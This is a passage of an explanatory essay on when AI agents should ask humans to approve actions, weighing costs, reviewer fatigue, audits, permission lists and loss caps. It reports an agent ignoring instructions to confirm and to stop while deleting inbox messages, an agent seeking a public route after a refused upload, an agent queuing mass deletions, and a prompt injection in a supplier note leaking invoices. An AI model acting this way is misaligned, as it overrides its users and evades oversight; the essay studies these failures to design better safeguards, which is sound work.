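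### Where users still approve actions themselves

In August, Anthropic still advised people to personally review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure, the live systems a business runs on. In *Running auto mode in production*, published on Anthropic's website, Vorwerck (2026) interviewed customers who already do this. Chad Kunsman, a cloud engineer at the software company Gusto, switches out of auto mode when a session touches live systems and checks each action by hand. He weighs the time he would save against the mistakes the agent could plausibly make and how catastrophic they would be.

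Other customers make exceptions for certain types of action. At Nuro, which develops self-driving technology, engineers use fixed settings to forbid the most dangerous commands, such as those that delete a folder and its contents. Kai Zhou, an engineer there, uses auto mode for all his coding but reads each review of a colleague's code before it goes out. Evan Magnussen of the healthcare company Garner Health set auto mode not to approve emails and chat messages, because he doesn't want Claude to act for him when he communicates with other people.

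About 10% of Gusto's sessions since mid-May included at least one block, which Vorwerck presents as evidence that the classifier is useful. This figure shows that the classifier is active, but not how many of the blocks were right or what it let through in the other 90% of sessions.

Anthropic has also stopped leaving some decisions to the classifier. No mode automatically approves certain deletions of critical folders, unless a user who has turned off the other checks also turns off this one. Companies can mark particular tools so that Claude Code always asks before using them. The classifier is now also supposed to block leaks of code and passwords, even if the user has asked for the action. To go ahead, the user has to switch to another mode or run the command herself.

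## Where people must still be asked

Anthropic's advice to check high-stakes changes by hand covers only one use of new human judgments, approving an action before it happens. People can also judge hypothetical cases before a system is deployed, or real cases after it has acted.

### Three jobs for a human answer

*Random audits* keep the overseer model trained and measure its accuracy. The shop needs them even for refunds, because otherwise nobody would notice if the model started approving refunds for opened earbuds. People can answer days later. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) lists batch review among the forms of human oversight for agents that act too often for people to approve each action.

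People must label *invented cases* before deployment. If the accountant judges a few hundred made-up bank account changes, the overseer model can learn about fraud before it processes a real case. These labels cover only frauds that somebody thought of.

*Answers before execution* are needed when an action is both unfamiliar and consequential. An answer that comes after the action is useless, and a careless one is nearly useless.

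Audits can't replace asking people before execution, because Christiano's coin would almost certainly not select the forged supplier email. Asking before execution can't replace audits either, because it covers only the cases that looked unusual and doesn't show how the model does on the rest. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026), a review of how developers build agents, describes systems that pause before consequential actions, systems that show people the results afterwards, and systems that run alone until they detect a risk. A developer may need more than one of these arrangements.

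### When a question is worth its cost

Suppose the overseer model has approved an action. Let m be the chance that the action is harmful anyway, L the loss if it is, h the chance that a person would stop it, and c the cost of asking her. Without a question, the expected loss is m × L. With one, it falls to m × (1 − h) × L, plus c. Asking is therefore worthwhile when

m × h × L > c.

If a $2 million payment has a 1 in 100,000 chance (m) of being lost when no one is asked, the expected loss is $20. Asking the accountant costs $5, for five minutes of her time at $60 an hour. If she would stop half of the harmful payments, asking prevents $10 of expected loss and is worth it. If she would stop only one in twenty, asking prevents $1 and isn't worth it. Asking breaks even if she would stop a quarter of them (h = 0.25).

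When h is low, the shop may do better by paying for a more thorough check than by not asking. A ten-minute call from the accountant to the supplier costs $10. If the call raises h to 0.95, it prevents $19 of expected loss, for a net gain of $9, compared with $5 for the quicker check.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) gives a similar rule for AI agents. It assumes that the person is always right (h = 1), so an agent should ask whenever its own chance of being right is below 1 − c/L. The cut-off is 75% if a mistake costs four times as much as a question, and 99.99975% for the $2 million payment.

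*Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) drops this assumption for an AI agent that can pass its task to a more capable one. At the last step, the agent should pass the task on if its chance of being right is below q − c/L, where q is the senior agent's chance of being right. An agent that is right 99.999% of the time should therefore never hand over to a senior agent that is right 99.9% of the time, because doing so would add more errors than it removed. The accountant can only approve or block payments, so she can be useful even if she is less reliable than the model. The only errors she can add are refusals of harmless payments, and c has to include their cost.

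### How much the person catches

The harmful actions that reach a person in this scheme are the ones the model missed, and she may also have trouble spotting them. In Anthropic's tester study, people stopped only 6 of the 116 dangerous commands that the classifier had allowed, so h was about 0.05.

What the person sees can change h a great deal. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* reports an experiment in which 80 volunteers made 960 decisions about an agent's requests, half of them harmful. People approved 55% of the harmful requests when an ordinary prompt briefly described the action, 43% when they saw its exact details, and 33% when they also saw the user's original instructions and a log of everything the agent had done. Other volunteers saw the same facts arranged to show what the action would cause in combination with earlier steps, and they approved 24%. The difference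 between 33% and 24% could be due to chance, but the overall drop from 55% is large.

In the rule, h rose from 0.45 to 0.76, which raises the value of asking about the $2 million payment from $9 to about $15. But people also refused 14% of harmless requests, up from 8%. If wrongly refusing a payment costs the shop $100 in delay and annoyance, the extra refusals cost about $6 per question and cancel nearly all of the gain. Half of the requests in the experiment were harmful, far more than in ordinary work, so both h and the share of wrong refusals could be lower at a real company.

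Each question may also make the next answer worse. *Oversight Has a Capacity* simulates a reviewer who catches everything in the first 25 requests, then becomes two percentage points less reliable with each further request, down to a minimum of 20%. In a set of 125 deliberately difficult actions, sending all of them to this reviewer let 57% of the dangerous ones through. The best policy sent 64% of the actions to the reviewer and let 42% of the dangerous ones through. The simulation assumes this pattern of fatigue and doesn't measure it in people, so it doesn't show what share of actions would be best to send to a real reviewer.

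If fatigue works roughly this way, c has to include the harm to later answers. Suppose an unnecessary question lowers h by 0.02 for ten later $2 million payments that day. Each payment has an expected loss of $20, so the question costs the shop $4 (10 × 0.02 × $20) on top of the accountant's time.

### When nobody knows how likely harm is

The rule depends on m, which is least certain for unfamiliar actions. An agent's own estimate is a poor substitute. According to *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem* (2026), a survey of approval systems, Microsoft's Agent Framework lets developers set a confidence level below which an agent asks for help. This works only if the agent's confidence is accurate.

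DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju tested eight language models on tasks such as predicting hotel cancellations and loan approvals. They inferred each model's confidence from how often it chose to ask. In two-thirds of 304 combinations of model and condition, the model overestimated its accuracy. Average accuracy was 75% to 80%, but the models' average estimates of their own accuracy ranged from 76% to 97%. Some models tended to act alone when they had about a 54% chance of being right, while others still tended to ask at 91%.

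The researchers then trained one model to work out the expected cost of each choice. When given the likely accuracy of its prediction, the model made the right choice almost every time, even on a kind of task it hadn't seen in training. Without that figure, it was right about 84% of the time. A model can learn the arithmetic, but it needs a good value for m. An accurate value matters much more for the shop's payments. If the overseer model uses 1 in 10 million for m when the true value is 1 in 100,000, it will value the question at 10 cents instead of $10.

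A more cautious method is to use the highest value of m that the evidence allows. Suppose the shop has a clean record on three million payments to usual accounts and on 300 payments to changed accounts. By the 3/n rule, m could be as high as one in a million for the usual accounts and one in 100 for the changed ones. With h at 0.5, a question about a $2 million payment is worth up to $1 for a usual account and $10,000 for a changed one. The shop would ask about the changed account because it has so little evidence about such accounts, even though most changes are honest.

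Used this way, the rule also gives the number of clean cases the shop needs before it can stop asking. With c at $5 and h at 0.5, that number is about 30 for a $100 refund and about 600,000 for a $2 million payment.

*Scan the Skill, Govern the Action* (2026) proposes a similar procedure for software agents. A class of action becomes automatic after a certain number of consecutive clean human approvals, and one rejection resets the count to zero. Because of the resets, an agent that only just meets the required standard needs an average of 202 approvals for writing documentation and 965 for changing a program's business logic. The first figure matches a required run of 29 clean approvals when one action in ten deserves rejection. With the same required run, an agent that deserves rejection only once in 100 actions would need about 34 approvals. The proposal never automates unrecoverable actions,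 because even a long clean record doesn't make the next failure repairable.

A clean record also means little if the person wasn't paying attention. If one action in ten is harmful and the reviewer stops every harmful one, the chance of 29 approvals in a row is about 5%. If she stops only one in twenty harmful actions, it is 86%. Participants in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a study of software practitioners, described clicking through familiar prompts and sometimes skipping review under time pressure. The Singapore Consensus recommends relaxing approval requirements for agents that demonstrate reliability, but random audits, with time to look into each case, would be better evidence of reliability than a history of approvals.

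### Losses that a company can't survive

Expected value treats a 1 in 100,000 chance of losing $2 million as equal to a certain loss of $20. That is reasonable for a large company that makes thousands of such payments, because the losses average out, but it is misleading for the shop, which a single $2 million loss would bankrupt.

Part of the problem is that L is too small. If the shop would have earned another $10 million over the coming years, bankruptcy costs it that money too, so L should be $12 million. But raising L doesn't solve the problem for a catastrophe in Christiano's sense, because no saving would justify even one.

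The shop could instead limit its total chance of ruin, which is closer to how Plaut and colleagues score a learner by its chance of getting through a whole run. Suppose the shop makes one $2 million payment a week, or about 500 in ten years. With m at 1 in 100,000, the chance of at least one ruinous payment is about 0.5%. If the owner will accept no more than 0.1%, the check on each payment needs an h of at least 0.8. Glancing at the email has an h of 0.5, so it isn't enough, but phoning the supplier is. The shop needs to compare costs only among checks that are good enough.

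For a changed account, m could be as high as 1%, so a single payment might use ten times the owner's whole allowance. The check would need an h of at least 0.9 to keep that payment alone within the allowance.

A limit on total risk still depends on m, and somebody has to choose the 0.1%. Unlike the rule based on expected value, the limit also shows that asking a person can be worthwhile every time and still leave too much risk.

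### Lists, refusals and plans

A simpler policy is to require approval for listed kinds of action, regardless of how risky anyone thinks they are. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) sorts actions into twelve classes by how reversible and consequential they are. The classes range from reading data to moving funds, filing reports with regulators, changing access permissions and creating further agents.

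A list needs no estimate of m, and an auditor can check whether the company followed it. A forged email can't override a rule such as "phone the supplier before paying an account for the first time", as long as ordinary software enforces the rule; instructing the agent to follow it isn't enough. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (Yan, 2026) cites a safety researcher who told an agent to confirm before acting. The agent began deleting messages from her real inbox without confirming and didn't stop when she told it to.

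But a list treats every action of one kind alike. If a company's agents took a million actions a day and 0.8% were irreversible, the share Anthropic estimated for its own programming interface, asking about every irreversible action would mean 8,000 questions a day. At a minute each, answering them would take about 17 people working full shifts, and most of the questions would concern things like routine emails. Under the rule m × h × L > c, the agents would send routine emails without asking, but they could also send an important one without asking if the estimate of m was wrong.

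*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) combines the two approaches. An agent asks a person when its chance of success is too low, the action is on a list of irreversible ones, or the cost is above a spending limit. The model that is 99.999% sure about the forged email would pass the confidence test, but the spending limit would still stop the $2 million payment.

People can also write their own lists, and Yan tested this with 113 people who don't work in software. They supervised a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for, such as buying a $25 airport lounge pass or reading private messages. One group had to approve or reject each action, and another only those that a model passed on to them. The third group chose "allow", "ask" or "never" in advance for each of four categories, such as spending money or deleting something.

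The third group blocked only about 40% of the unrequested actions, compared with 60% for people who reviewed every action and 54% for those who worked with the model. They had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they put off most decisions until later. Although they were asked fewer questions than the people who reviewed every action, they approved two-thirds of the unrequested actions they were asked about, while that group approved 40%.

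The unrequested actions were mostly minor, and some participants may simply have wanted the lounge pass. Yan also added people to the third group after the random assignment, so the comparison isn't fully randomised. Still, the result gives little support to the idea that people who write a rule will enforce it when asked.

Refusing by default doesn't depend on anyone's attention. The shop lists permitted actions instead of dangerous ones and blocks everything else, including actions nobody foresaw. The system in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* similarly blocks actions when the evidence is incomplete. It classes each action as allowed, forbidden or unknown, and blocks all but the allowed ones. In a test with one agent, it cut the share of unsafe effects that occurred from 43.3% to 5.0%, with a small loss of useful work.

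An agent that is refused may look for another way. Anthropic describes an agent that failed to upload a report to an internal drive and then tried to publish it on a public code-sharing site. The classifier stopped it, but a list that covered only the internal drive would not have. A refusal therefore has to cover the result, not just one command. Refusal also doesn't help when holding an action is itself harmful, as with the hospital's drug doses.

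Asking a person to approve a whole plan replaces many small questions with one substantial one. Claude Code users reject plans far more often than individual requests, so people at least engage with plans. But a plan can't settle details that come up later. If the accountant approves "pay this month's suppliers" on Monday and the forged email arrives on Wednesday, her approval doesn't cover the new account. *Plan-Then-Execute* (2025), an experiment with agents as daily assistants, treats involvement in the plan and in each step as separate chances to catch mistakes.

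The shop can attach limits to the plan, such as a list of accounts and a maximum for each, and send any departure back to the accountant. *Guarded Commits* (2026) requires human approval just before the one step that nobody can undo, and the agent can do everything up to that point without interruption. When an agent proposes a change to shared code, for instance, the reviewer sees the change, the test results and the project's policies together before the code is merged.

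### Sorting actions by their stakes

All of these arrangements need a way to recognise which actions to ask about. People would have to look at every action to do this themselves, so developers often use a model. *Magentic-UI* (2025), a system in which people and agents work together, uses a language model to judge whether each action is irreversible, potentially harmful or impactful, and instructs it to require approval when unsure. Under its instructions, submitting a form or making a purchase needs approval, but creating or opening files generally doesn't. Claude Code's auto mode made a similar exception, so many of the actions in the test by Ji and colleagues skipped the classifier.

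A model told to ask when unsure will still make the mistakes it is confident about. Yan built a classifier that used descriptions of software tools to sort them by what they could do, such as deleting or spending. Under a simulated rule banning one category, the classifier failed to stop 14% of the tools in that category. Sending uncertain cases to the user cut this to 11%, but raised the share of other tools that were needlessly interrupted from 4% to 7%. Most of the misses remained because the classifier was confident about those tools. Yan chose many of the tools for being ambiguous or high-stakes, so the miss rate on ordinary tools may be lower.

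If the shop's sorter missed 14% of dangerous payments and the accountant stopped half of those she saw, together they would stop 43 of every 100 dangerous payments. Even if she stopped every one she saw, they would stop only 86.

The result is worse if the sorter and the overseer model make the same mistakes. Both might classify the forged email as an ordinary request from a supplier of ten years, so the overseer model would approve the payment and the sorter wouldn't send it to a person. Training the two models separately may reduce this overlap, but if both receive only the email, neither has the information needed to detect the forgery.

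Agents are also poor judges of the stakes of their own tasks. In one *AgentAbstain* test, the instructions changed from internal analysis to mass public distribution, and the agent went ahead without asking for confirmation.

The stakes may not be visible in any single action. In an example from *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, a user tells an agent to send an auditor only summary totals. Instructions hidden in a supplier's note lead the agent to copy the raw invoices into a report, and the agent then asks to send that report to the auditor. The recipient is approved and the file name looks ordinary, so a sorter that checks only the email would pass it. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* raises the same problem for groups of agents, which can together carry out an action that none could take alone.

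It helps to sort cases by facts recorded outside the model. Ordinary software can check the amount of a payment and whether the shop has paid the account before, however convincing the email is. The system in the invoice example records where each file's contents came from, so it can detect that the report contains raw invoices. In a test, it detected 89.2% of 120 violations. Reviewers would get no alert for the violations it missed, and somebody still has to decide which facts to record.

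Random audits can measure how often the sorter fails if they include actions it didn't send to anyone. The shop could select part of its daily sample in proportion to the money involved, so that it checks large payments far more often than refunds. These audits come too late to stop a ruinous payment, but they can reveal, before a fraudulent one arrives, that the sorter is letting large payments through without asking anyone.

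### Lowering the stakes instead

A developer can reduce the potential harm from a wrong approval instead of asking people more often. Some measures reduce ρ, the maximum loss from one decision, and others reduce k, the latency.

| Measure | Example | What it reduces |
|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | The model handles refunds only up to $20 | ρ |
| Undo period | The shop holds payments to new accounts for two days | ρ, if someone checks in time |
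| Staged release of a change | New customer terms reach 1% of customers first | ρ |
| Staged release of a model | A new overseer model handles 1% of refunds first | k for the new model |
| Isolation | An agent works on a copy of the customer records | ρ |
| Faster retraining | The shop retrains hourly instead of nightly | k |

Limiting the possible loss on each refund decision left to the model to $20 instead of $100 reduces ρk from $2 million to $400,000. Retraining every hour reduces k from 20,000 to about 830. Together, the two measures reduce ρk to about $17,000.

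Faster retraining helps less than these figures suggest, because the shop would still get only about five human labels on earbuds a day. The model would take almost as long to learn the rule unless the shop also asked people more often.

A cap on each payment can also fail, because a thief who can't get $2 million at once may get 2,000 payments of $1,000. Capping the total paid to new accounts between retrainings prevents this and limits ρk directly, however many decisions the model makes.

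Caps also reduce the number of questions. If m for a new account could be as high as 1% and h is 0.5, asking is worth $5 for a $1,000 payment. For smaller payments, a $5 question costs more than it saves, so the shop could let the model pay small bills to new accounts and ask the accountant only about large ones.

An undo period gives a slow reviewer the same power as a fast one, because her answer still arrives before the harm is final. It works only if someone checks during that period. If there is an 80% chance that the accountant or the real supplier notices a fraud within two days, the expected loss from a fraudulent payment falls from $2 million to $400,000, but one in five such frauds still bankrupts the shop.

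Isolation and limits on scale also protect against a gate's own mistakes. Anthropic reports that one of its agents tried to shut down programs across about two thousand units of running software and queued deletions that would have destroyed training jobs on hundreds of graphics processors. The classifier caught this. If it hadn't, only a limit on scale, such as ten units per command, would have kept the damage small. With such limits in place, Christiano's low-stakes argument can cover the remaining errors, if the labels are good.

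Some stakes are hard to lower. An agent that works on a copy of the shop's records can't leak the live ones, but it could leak the copy if it has internet access, and an undo period doesn't help once customer data is public. A surgeon can't test an operation on a small part of the patient first. Caps and delays also make the system less useful, and a supplier who expects $2 million today won't accept $1,000 now and the rest after a month of audits.
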